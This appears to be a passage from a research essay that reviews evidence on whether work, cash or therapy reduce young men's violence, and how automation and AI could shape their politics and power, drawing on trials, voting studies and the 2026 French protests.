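After ten years, men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the comparison group, which averaged 1.8 per man every two weeks. Nearly all the improvement came from the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. Of 30 experts polled before the ten-year results, almost all expected therapy alone to have no effect by then.

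Most men used the $200 to start a small business, such as a market stall. The money raised incomes for a few months, but within a year most of the businesses had failed because of theft, illness or seizure by the authorities. Blattman and colleagues suspect that cash helped men who had also received therapy because it gave them time to practise living differently. A man with a little money could dress decently and pay for a room without stealing.

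The results rely on the men's own reports, although Liberian researchers who spent several days with 240 of them after a year found that their survey answers were usually accurate. The therapy did not clearly reduce deaths. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died. About a quarter of these deaths were violent, mostly killings by mobs who suspected the men of theft.

### Summer jobs in American cities

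Heller's *Empowering youth through summer jobs* studied 1,634 teenagers from 13 schools in violent parts of Chicago. A lottery offered some of them eight weeks of part-time, minimum-wage work in places such as summer camps and community gardens, with an adult mentor for about every ten pupils. Half of those offered jobs spent ten of their 25 paid hours a week on lessons in managing emotions and conflict.

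Over the next 16 months, police made 5.1 arrests for violent crime per 100 pupils offered a job, compared with 9.1 among those not offered one, a fall of 43 per cent. Arrests for theft and drugs did not clearly change. The lessons made no difference, unlike the therapy in Monrovia. Most of the fall in violence came after the jobs had ended, so the programme did more than keep teenagers busy. But the fall amounts to only about 29 arrests, and 62 per cent of the pupils were girls.

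New York's programme was much larger and had a different result. *The Effects of Youth Employment on Crime* (Kessler, Tahamont and colleagues, 2021) matched criminal records to 163,447 young people who had entered lotteries for summer jobs between 2005 and 2008. Those who took part were 17 per cent less likely to be arrested that summer. The effect came almost entirely from the 3 per cent of applicants with a previous arrest, because few of the others got into trouble anyway.

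In New York, Kessler and colleagues found no clear effect on arrests in the five years after the summer. The results of a smaller study in Boston were closer to Chicago's. Boston prosecutors brought 35 per cent fewer violent-crime charges against participants in the 17 months after the programme, and again the effect came from the few who had been in trouble before. New York took applicants from across the city, while Chicago chose schools in violent areas and sent mentors to the workplace, but nobody knows whether that explains the difference in results.

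The programmes may save lives, though. J-PAL's *The Effects of Youth Employment* reports that New York participants were 18 per cent less likely to die in the following years, mostly because fewer young men died. Fewer homicides probably account for much of this.

*The Promises of Summer Youth Employment Programs* (Li and Jackson-Spieker, 2022) reviewed 13 papers on four cities and found that summer jobs consistently reduced young people's trouble with the law but mostly did not help them find work later. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *US style summer jobs programme expands across England and Wales*, such programmes cut violence by 36 per cent while they last, though that figure is based on just two American studies.

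### The same money, with and without work

None of these trials separates the value of having a job from the value of the wage. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally take ordinary jobs. About 70 per cent were men, and their average age was under 30. One group received about $5.30 a week for answering a short survey. Another group earned the same amount for walking around their part of the camp four times a day, about three days a week, and recording what their neighbours were doing. A comparison group received about 60 cents a week.

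After eight weeks, work had improved an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units. Cash alone had improved it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Work also reduced the share of people with depression by ten percentage points, from a very high level. The researchers then offered the workers another week. About 70 per cent were willing to work without pay, and more than half chose unpaid work over $2.50 for answering a short survey.

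Hussam and colleagues also asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher if they had worked and lower if they had only received cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. In a community that expects men to provide, a payment may remind a man that he isn't doing so. The men's rankings are the most direct evidence in any of these trials that work gives men standing, although the researchers didn't ask the men's families whether they agreed.

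The trial did not measure crime. In a game played for real money, people who had worked took more risks than those who had received only cash. This may be healthy if they did so because they felt more secure, but happier men are not always more cautious.

### What young adults do with a guaranteed income

In 2020, the American research group OpenResearch began giving 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that those given $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and that the share who had a job or were looking for one was two percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They also spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more money to other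 people. Younger recipients may also have studied more.

A German trial gave about 120 people aged 21 to 40, all living alone, €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives.

Neither trial was mainly about violence, but an older Canadian experiment offers some evidence on it. In the 1970s, the government guaranteed a minimum income to everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Pilar Gonalons-Pons later compared Dauphin with similar towns and found that both violent and property crime fell. That is encouraging, but many other things can change the crime rate of one small town.

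These results make it unlikely that a basic income would turn most young adults into idlers or criminals. They are less informative about a future in which employers don't want young adults, because the recipients in Texas and Germany could keep their jobs, knew the payments would end and lived among people who worked.

### Work camps and military service

The Civilian Conservation Corps is the closest historical example of a large government work program for young men. Between 1933 and 1942, about three million Americans, mostly unmarried and under 26, lived in camps where they planted trees, fought fires and built parks. They earned $30 a month and sent most of it home. In *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, Anna Aizer and colleagues found that men who served longer grew taller, lived longer and earned more over their lives, although service did not help them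 find work soon afterwards. The study did not measure violence, and length of service was not assigned at random, so the men who stayed longer may have differed from those who left earlier.

Ryan Johnson, Shawn Kantor and Price Fishback estimated that a 10 per cent rise in relief spending per person reduced property crime by about 1.5 per cent in American cities in the 1930s. Relief that required work may have reduced crime more than payments alone, perhaps because it left men with less free time.

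Job Corps, a later American programme that trains young people, mostly in residential centres, used a lottery to decide which applicants to offer a place. About 29 per cent of those offered a place were arrested in the next four years, compared with 33 per cent of those turned away.

Military service has a worse record. Argentina chose conscripts by lottery, and the men who served were more likely to get a criminal record later, even if they served in peacetime. Swedish conscripts also committed more crime after leaving the army, especially if they were poor or had offended before. In Denmark, service reduced later property crime, but not violent crime, among young men who had already offended. The Argentine and Swedish results suggest that conscripting young men to give them purpose could increase crime.

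### What does the work?

The simplest explanation for these effects, that the men had more money, fits only some of the evidence. In Monrovia, $200 alone did not clearly reduce crime even after a month, while incomes were still higher. Blattman and Annan also mention a cash programme in Uganda that greatly increased young people's earnings but hardly changed their social and political behaviour. In Brazil, however, unemployment insurance prevented the rise in crime that otherwise followed layoffs, until the payments stopped. Regular payments may do more to keep a newly laid-off man from stealing than a single gift does to stop a man who already lives by theft.

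Keeping men busy matters somewhat, and it would explain why the effect in New York appeared during the summer and was hard to detect afterwards. But busyness cannot explain why violence in Chicago fell mainly after the jobs ended, or why the Liberians waiting for $100 did less illegal work without farming more. The Rohingya refugees who worked spent the rest of their time much as the others did, and filling idle hours did not seem to be the reason they felt better.

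The best evidence that future rewards keep men out of trouble comes from the Liberians who were waiting for one. A career can keep men out of trouble for much longer, as the hope of a higher degree seems to have done for China's gentry. An unconditional basic income does not reward good behaviour in this way. A government could make some payments depend on finishing a course or staying out of prison, but the poorest men would probably lose them most often.

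Therapy did not depend on a job or a promised reward, so it worked in some other way. After ten years, the men who had received both therapy and cash were more patient and thought better of themselves. But the researchers found no clear change in whether men identified with mainstream society, though encouraging this was one of the therapy's main aims. They also measured so many possible causes that some of these links may be due to chance.

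Respect is the hardest explanation to test, because most of the trials did not measure it. The Rohingya men's higher rank in their families supports this explanation. In Chicago, violent crime fell but theft did not, which also supports it if many fights there were about status. But teenagers who have learned to deal with a difficult boss may also be better at walking away from an argument, which could explain the Chicago result too.

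Such trials also cannot show what would happen if a whole generation received the same help. In Monrovia, the researchers recruited less than 1 per cent of the men in each neighbourhood. If a programme persuaded most of a city's drug dealers to stop, other men might take over their customers. A job that raises a man above his unemployed neighbours might also do less for him once they have jobs too.

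### Do made-up jobs earn respect?

No trial has tested how people feel about work that everyone knows a machine could do better. The Liberian farmers grew food that people needed, and the camp counsellors in Chicago looked after children. It is debatable whether jobs that exist mainly to occupy people would also give them standing.

The Rohingya trial is the best evidence that made-up jobs might give men status. Researchers invented the job, and it still raised men's opinion of their place in the family. The workers were happier the more recently they had worked a shift, so having a job in name was not all that mattered. Hussam and colleagues also cite a study in which 94 per cent of people whose jobs sociologists regard as useless or alienating considered their own work meaningful. This fits Jahoda's view that almost any job brings some respect, and it fits the contentment of public employees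 in the Gulf.

The Conservation Corps was popular too, with 82 per cent of Americans supporting its camps in a 1936 Gallup poll, though supporting the camps is not quite the same as admiring the men in them. The work was hard, and anyone could see the new trees and trails.

But the refugees did not think their job was made up, because the researchers told them that charities needed the information to provide better services. Only 11 per cent of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so simply having a job set them apart. If a man learned that a camera could record his neighbours' activities more accurately, he might feel foolish instead of useful.

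The public can turn against created jobs. The Works Progress Administration, the main American work-relief agency of the late 1930s, built roads, schools and airports, but critics joked that its initials stood for "We Poke Along". Newspapers mocked relief projects as "boondoggles", meaning pointless work at public expense. A man's neighbours may see such a job as welfare rather than real work.

People can also lose interest in a task they would otherwise enjoy if it seems pointless. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely and colleagues paid Harvard students to build Lego figures, offering slightly less for each new one. Some students watched the experimenter take apart their finished figures for them to rebuild. These students stopped after about seven figures on average, while those whose figures stayed on the desk built more than ten. The experiment measured willingness to work, not status,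 and lasted less than an afternoon. But it suggests that people notice when their work has no result, even if the pay is the same.

Ambitious men may be the hardest to satisfy. In Jacobs's survey, workers driven by status were the most willing to leave their jobs, so they would probably be quick to quit one that impressed nobody. By Hirsch's argument, if the government guaranteed everyone the same job, having it would no longer distinguish anyone.

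Selective, difficult work could restore some distinction. A mountain rescue team that rejects most applicants and trains the rest for a year gives its members a status that a guaranteed job cannot. It also creates rejected applicants, though a country could soften this by having many such teams, each with its own standards.

Whether work reduces violence probably also depends on the kind of task. Parents might want a person to coach their children's football team even if a machine knew more about tactics, but nobody needs a person to retype a document that software has already typed. Much of the work in the American summer programmes was at day camps and nurseries, so their results are better evidence about jobs like coaching than about jobs like retyping.

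A trial could test this directly by offering men the same task at the same wage, telling half of them and their families that a machine does it better, and later asking both the men and their families how much they respect the work.

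## How would young men's discontent reach politics in a rich country?

In a rich country with fair elections and a strong police force, discontented young men are more likely to vote for radical parties, or not to vote, than to take up arms. When industrial robots spread through Western Europe, the radical right gained a few percentage points among the people most exposed to them, but young men did not drive that gain. In autumn 2026, young people in France marched and blocked schools, mainly over run-down classrooms and high prices. AI could also weaken people's control over their governments, and discontented men might then be unable to change much.

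### Robots and the radical right

Factory robots are the best-studied recent case of machines taking over work that men used to do. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) tested whether radical-right parties, which combine nationalism with hostility to immigration, did better where industry had installed more robots. They studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016.

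The researchers estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread. Suppose car makers install ten robots per 1,000 workers and other factories install one. A region with 10 per cent of its workers in car plants and 10 per cent in other factories gains 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers, while one with 2 per cent in car plants and 18 per cent in other factories gains 0.38.

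Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be more content, so a simple comparison could understate the effect of robots on the radical right's vote. The researchers therefore predicted how many robots each country would install from the number that the same industries installed in other countries. On this estimate, one standard deviation more exposure to robots raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7 per cent.

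The researchers also studied nearly 100,000 individual voters. For each one, they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, schooling and region would probably have had in the early 1990s, and how easily machines could do those jobs. They didn't use voters' present jobs because a man who lost a factory job to a robot may now work as a cleaner, which would hide his loss. Their method also counts a man who never got the factory job his father had, so it is a better parallel to AI's effect on beginners than a study of layoffs would be. One standard deviation more exposure to automation raised a person's chance of voting for the radical right by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers rated the jobs. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

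The mainstream left lost votes among these people, even though they might have gained from its welfare policies. Anelli and colleagues suggest that its promises had lost credibility and that weaker unions no longer connected workers to it. They also cite an experiment in which participants asked to propose layoffs chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when the company was simply restructuring.

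The later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the link between exposure to robots and radical-right support held after allowing for hostility to immigrants and feelings of threatened status. Lost standing is therefore probably not the only reason. Bocconi University, where the three worked, puts the effect at 3.5 points between voters at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

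Robots mostly replaced manual workers, while AI threatens office workers. Anelli and colleagues cite British research in which educated workers who had gained from computers became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. If AI makes such workers worse off, the robot studies are a poor guide to which party they will choose.

### Fear of falling behind

Men can change how they vote even if they keep their jobs. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom who did routine work, such as clerical or assembly jobs. These jobs still made up 25 to 30 per cent of employment in rich democracies. Their number was falling mainly because more people left them and fewer entered them, while many existing workers stayed until they retired. Kurer found that people moved towards right-wing populists when they felt their social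 standing was falling, and that unemployment and hardship did not have this effect.

Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, measured that feeling more directly, using surveys that asked people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder of social position. Across 15 countries, the predicted chance of voting for the populist right was about 6 per cent for people in the upper middle of the ladder and about 11 per cent for those in the lower middle, after allowing for income, education and occupation.

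Gidron and Hall also tracked men aged 30 to 65 without a degree. Between about 1990 and 2014, these men's ranking of their own status fell relative to the national average in 10 of 12 countries. Women without a degree gained on them, and by 2014 ranked themselves higher than the men did in five countries, including Germany and the United States. Gidron and Hall acknowledge that they did not follow the same people over time and cannot prove that falling status changed anyone's vote. A man might also rank himself lower because a populist politician has told him that people like him no longer matter.

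The risk of losing a job also seems to matter. In Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025), the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi reports on 11 European countries between 2002 and 2018. He and his co-author measured risk by the unemployment rate among people of the same occupation, age group and sex. As risk rose from low to high, the predicted chance of voting for the radical right rose from 6 to 15 per cent. People with secure jobs were also more likely to vote for the radical right if their partner's job was at risk. AI threatens many jobs that young women hold, so their boyfriends and husbands might turn to the radical right too.

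The political scientist Silja Häusermann argues that unemployed people and those in insecure work, mostly in services, tend not to vote. She attributes the rise of the populist right to manufacturing workers whose jobs used to be well protected. If she and Kurer are right, a 45-year-old office manager whose profession is losing ground because of AI might turn to a populist to defend his position, while a 23-year-old who never got into the profession, and so has no position to defend, might not vote.

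The evidence on robots and status does not point to young men in particular. Gidron and Hall's main group excluded men under 30. When Anelli and colleagues dropped everyone born after 1980, the link with nationalist parties became slightly stronger and the link with the radical right slightly weaker, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

### Why welfare spending did not stop the shift

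*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 rounds of an international survey and compared countries by their early-retirement benefits, public services and labour-market rules. Workers exposed to new technology were more likely than others to vote for right-wing populists, and also for the mainstream left. Differences in compensation had little effect, which suggests that voters were not angry only about money. Where spending and regulation did make a difference, exposed workers voted more for both the left and the populists.

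Gingrich's finding on the left conflicts with that of Anelli and colleagues, perhaps because Gingrich studied technological change in general and they studied robots. *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary by IFOW, a British institute that studies work, suggests that losing income pushes people towards the left while losing status pushes them towards the populist right, so benefits address only the loss of income. It recommends helping people to succeed in the new economy, as well as compensating those who lose out.

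A basic income might therefore keep a man out of poverty without changing how he votes. But the policies Gingrich compared were much smaller than a basic income, and governments may have spent more where workers were already angrier. Abou-Chadi also thinks cuts to public services have created grievances the far right can exploit, so the weak effect of extra spending does not mean governments can safely cut spending.

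### How young men have voted since 2024

The radical right has grown a good deal since the robot studies ended. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* reports that Alternative for Germany (AfD) rose from 10.4 per cent of the vote in 2021 to 20.8 per cent in 2025, and Austria's Freedom Party from 16.2 per cent in 2019 to 28.9 per cent in 2024.

Young men have contributed to this, but not consistently. German exit polls in 2025 put the AfD at roughly a quarter of the vote among men under 25, but the party did better among people aged 35 to 44 than among under-25s as a whole. The socialist Left party came first among under-25s, largely because of young women's votes. In South Korea's presidential election that June, about three-quarters of men in their twenties voted for one of two conservative candidates, while most women of that age voted for the liberal winner.

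Young American men have moved both right and left. AP VoteCast, a very large voter survey, found that 56 per cent of men under 30 voted for Donald Trump in 2024, up from 41 per cent in 2020, though the main exit poll put his 2024 share at about half. In 2025, exit polls found that most young men who voted in Virginia and New Jersey backed the Democratic candidates for governor, and in New York City about two-thirds of male voters under 30 chose the socialist Zohran Mamdani. According to an opinion essay in UnHerd (2026), many young city-dwellers whose prospects fell after the 2008 recession joined left-wing movements such as Occupy Wall Street, while many young men shut out of elite institutions today turn to Trump's movement. The New York result suggests that a similar grievance can still move young men to the left.

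These swings are hard to blame on AI, because most young men do not work in the occupations most exposed to it. In the American payroll data, young women in exposed jobs did worse than young men, yet young men moved further towards Trump. Men and women may react differently to the same setback, but disputes over gender, immigration and prices were also important in these elections.

Young men's votes also have limited influence in ageing countries. If men under 30 cast 7 per cent of all votes and a fifth of them switched to a radical party because of AI, the party's national share would rise by 1.4 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but the party would need many older voters to win power.

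Some opposition to AI goes into local politics. UnHerd's essay describes a county in Pennsylvania that refused to rezone land for a data centre after residents warned of higher electricity bills, and campaigners in Arizona who collected enough signatures for a public vote on where data centres can be built. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, have both supported limits on such projects. Far more people have joined this opposition than have taken part in violent attacks on AI companies, and it gives them goals they can achieve.

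### The French protests of autumn 2026

France had the largest youth protests reported in Europe that autumn. *High School Protests Have French Establishment on the Ropes* (2026), an article in the American left-wing magazine Jacobin, traces them to dilapidated classrooms in the Paris suburbs at the start of the school year and accuses the government of responding with violent repression.

In France, pupils aged about 15 to 18 blocked the entrances to their schools to demand repairs, smaller classes and more university places, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Dozens of high schools in France blockaded*. Protesters also called for €10 billion of investment in education and the repeal of Parcoursup, the national website for university applications, according to a caption in the newspaper's *Limited French school protests resume as holidays end*.

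The movement then attracted adults worried about the cost of living. The Straits Times' *French school blockades to restart from Nov 2* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of people marched on 31 October, the third consecutive weekend of demonstrations. The government had offered concessions during the school holiday, but a pupils' leader said they did not go far enough. On 3 November, officials counted 48 blocked schools out of 3,700, while a pupils' union put the number at 500. Pupils were still blocking dozens of schools a week later, according to CNA's *French students block dozens of schools* (2026). By 14 November, Outlook India's *France Protests* (2026) was describing nationwide riots.

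Neither AI nor jobs appear among the demands in these reports. The pupils who asked for more university places presumably still saw a degree as a way into a conventional career. They might also have worried about jobs, since permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. Even so, the protests are better evidence of how quickly a dispute about schools can spread than of how AI affects politics.

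School protests are weak evidence about young men, because girls attend the same schools. Riots usually draw a higher share of men than marches do. After the French riots of summer 2023, which began when a policeman shot a teenager, government inspectors found that about nine in ten of the convicted adults they studied were men. A peaceful movement can therefore give some young men an opportunity for violence even if they don't share its aims.

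*From incels to rioters* (Smolyakov, 2026) connects the youth protests in several European countries with economic insecurity and a rise in extremism among the young. In Britain, children and teenagers made up 19 per cent of terrorism arrests in 2023 (42 people), up from 3 per cent in 2002–03 (eight people). In France, prosecutors brought terrorism cases against 18 minors in 2024, up from two in 2022. These numbers are too small to explain why hundreds of thousands of people marched, and some of the rise may come from police paying more attention to what teenagers write online.

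### Does a government still need its young men?

Votes, strikes and riots change policy only if a government has reason to respond. Rudolf Laine argues that AI able to replace human labour would take away much of that reason. Since the industrial revolution, he says, a strong state has needed skilled workers and prosperous customers, which gave it reason to educate people and leave them fairly free. The need for soldiers had a similar effect. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because so many men without a vote had fought for it. If machines did the work and the fighting, a state could grow strong without investing in its people.

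Laine also expects ambitious people without money to lose their main way of rising. At present, money cannot easily buy talent, because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. The space company Blue Origin, for example, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has beaten it decisively. With talented AI systems, an investor could run as many copies as he could afford, so whoever had the most capital would usually win. A clever young man from a poor family would have little to offer that the investor couldn't buy.

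| How people put pressure on a government | Why it has worked | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Governments can lose office | Little, as long as elections stay fair |
| Striking | Output and tax revenue fall | Machines keep working |
| Rioting or rebelling | Rulers depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse orders | Machines do not sympathise with the crowd |
| Offering rare talent | Firms and states compete for able outsiders | Firms and states can copy AI systems instead |

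People can have political influence without being economically useful. The French pupils had no jobs, so they could not hurt the economy by refusing to work, but the government offered them concessions within two months. Pensioners do not work either, and governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. But pupils are future workers, and pensioners benefit from laws that earlier generations of workers won. Adults whom nobody expects to work again might get less sympathy.

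Laine accepts that democracy is the best protection, but worries that a country that spends heavily on its citizens may fall behind one that spends the money on machines. The experience of oil states suggests that institutions matter a great deal. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the income widely. The Gulf monarchies also paid their citizens, and Saudi Arabia raised its payments in 2011, when other Arab governments were falling. But the Saudi king was responding to the danger of revolt, so this example is reassuring only if revolt remains possible.

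### Could people still revolt?

Governments have often fallen because their own forces changed sides. In February 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds in Petrograd joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Soldiers also began the Wuchang revolt that brought down China's last dynasty. Drones and armed robots would obey whoever controlled them, and facial recognition cameras could help the police find the organisers of a protest before it started.

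No rich country has yet replaced its police or soldiers with machines, and automated forces would have weaknesses too. People would have to own, maintain and program them, and a quarrel among those people could be more dangerous than a mutiny. Rebels can also buy cheap drones. Laine thinks automation could make coups easier or harder, because fewer people would have to agree to one but software could set stricter limits on who may give orders.

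AI could also weaken a state by reducing its revenue. In rich countries, income taxes and social insurance contributions raise about half of tax revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If wages supplied half of all revenue and AI cut the total wage bill by a fifth, the government would lose a tenth of its revenue just as more people claimed benefits. It could make up the loss by taxing the companies that own the machines, but they might move their profits abroad or lobby against the tax. In Turchin's theory, a state short of money is especially vulnerable, above all when its elites are divided. Lawyers and journalists who lose their careers would be well placed to lead other discontented people, a risk UnHerd's essay also describes.

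### Unrest or stagnation?

If Laine is right, the long-term danger is a society in which nothing changes. His best case is a country like a much richer and less equal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without inherited capital can compete only within their own social circle. Young men there might be as frustrated as Turchin expects but unable to do anything about it. The country would look stable from outside, with few strikes and no barricades.

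Laine expects voters to go on preferring human politicians, so politics might remain one of the few routes to status open to young men. But the number of seats in parliament would not grow, and ambitious people would face more competition for them. Some of those who lost might start political movements, and politics could then be turbulent even if the economy stagnated.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two theories of gradual loss of control for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The greatest disruption might therefore come from the expectation of powerful AI, before the technology has replaced most workers.

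This objection applies to Laine's long-term scenario too. Voters who believed they were about to lose their influence could use it while they still had it, for example to pass a tax on AI companies or write a basic income into the constitution. But opposition does not always succeed. Past movements also faced states that needed workers and soldiers, a need Laine expects to disappear.

If AI closes off careers while governments still depend on taxing wages and on people to police the streets, discontented men will have reasons to protest and the means to be heard. They will have far less power if governments automate their police and find other sources of revenue before AI closes off those careers.
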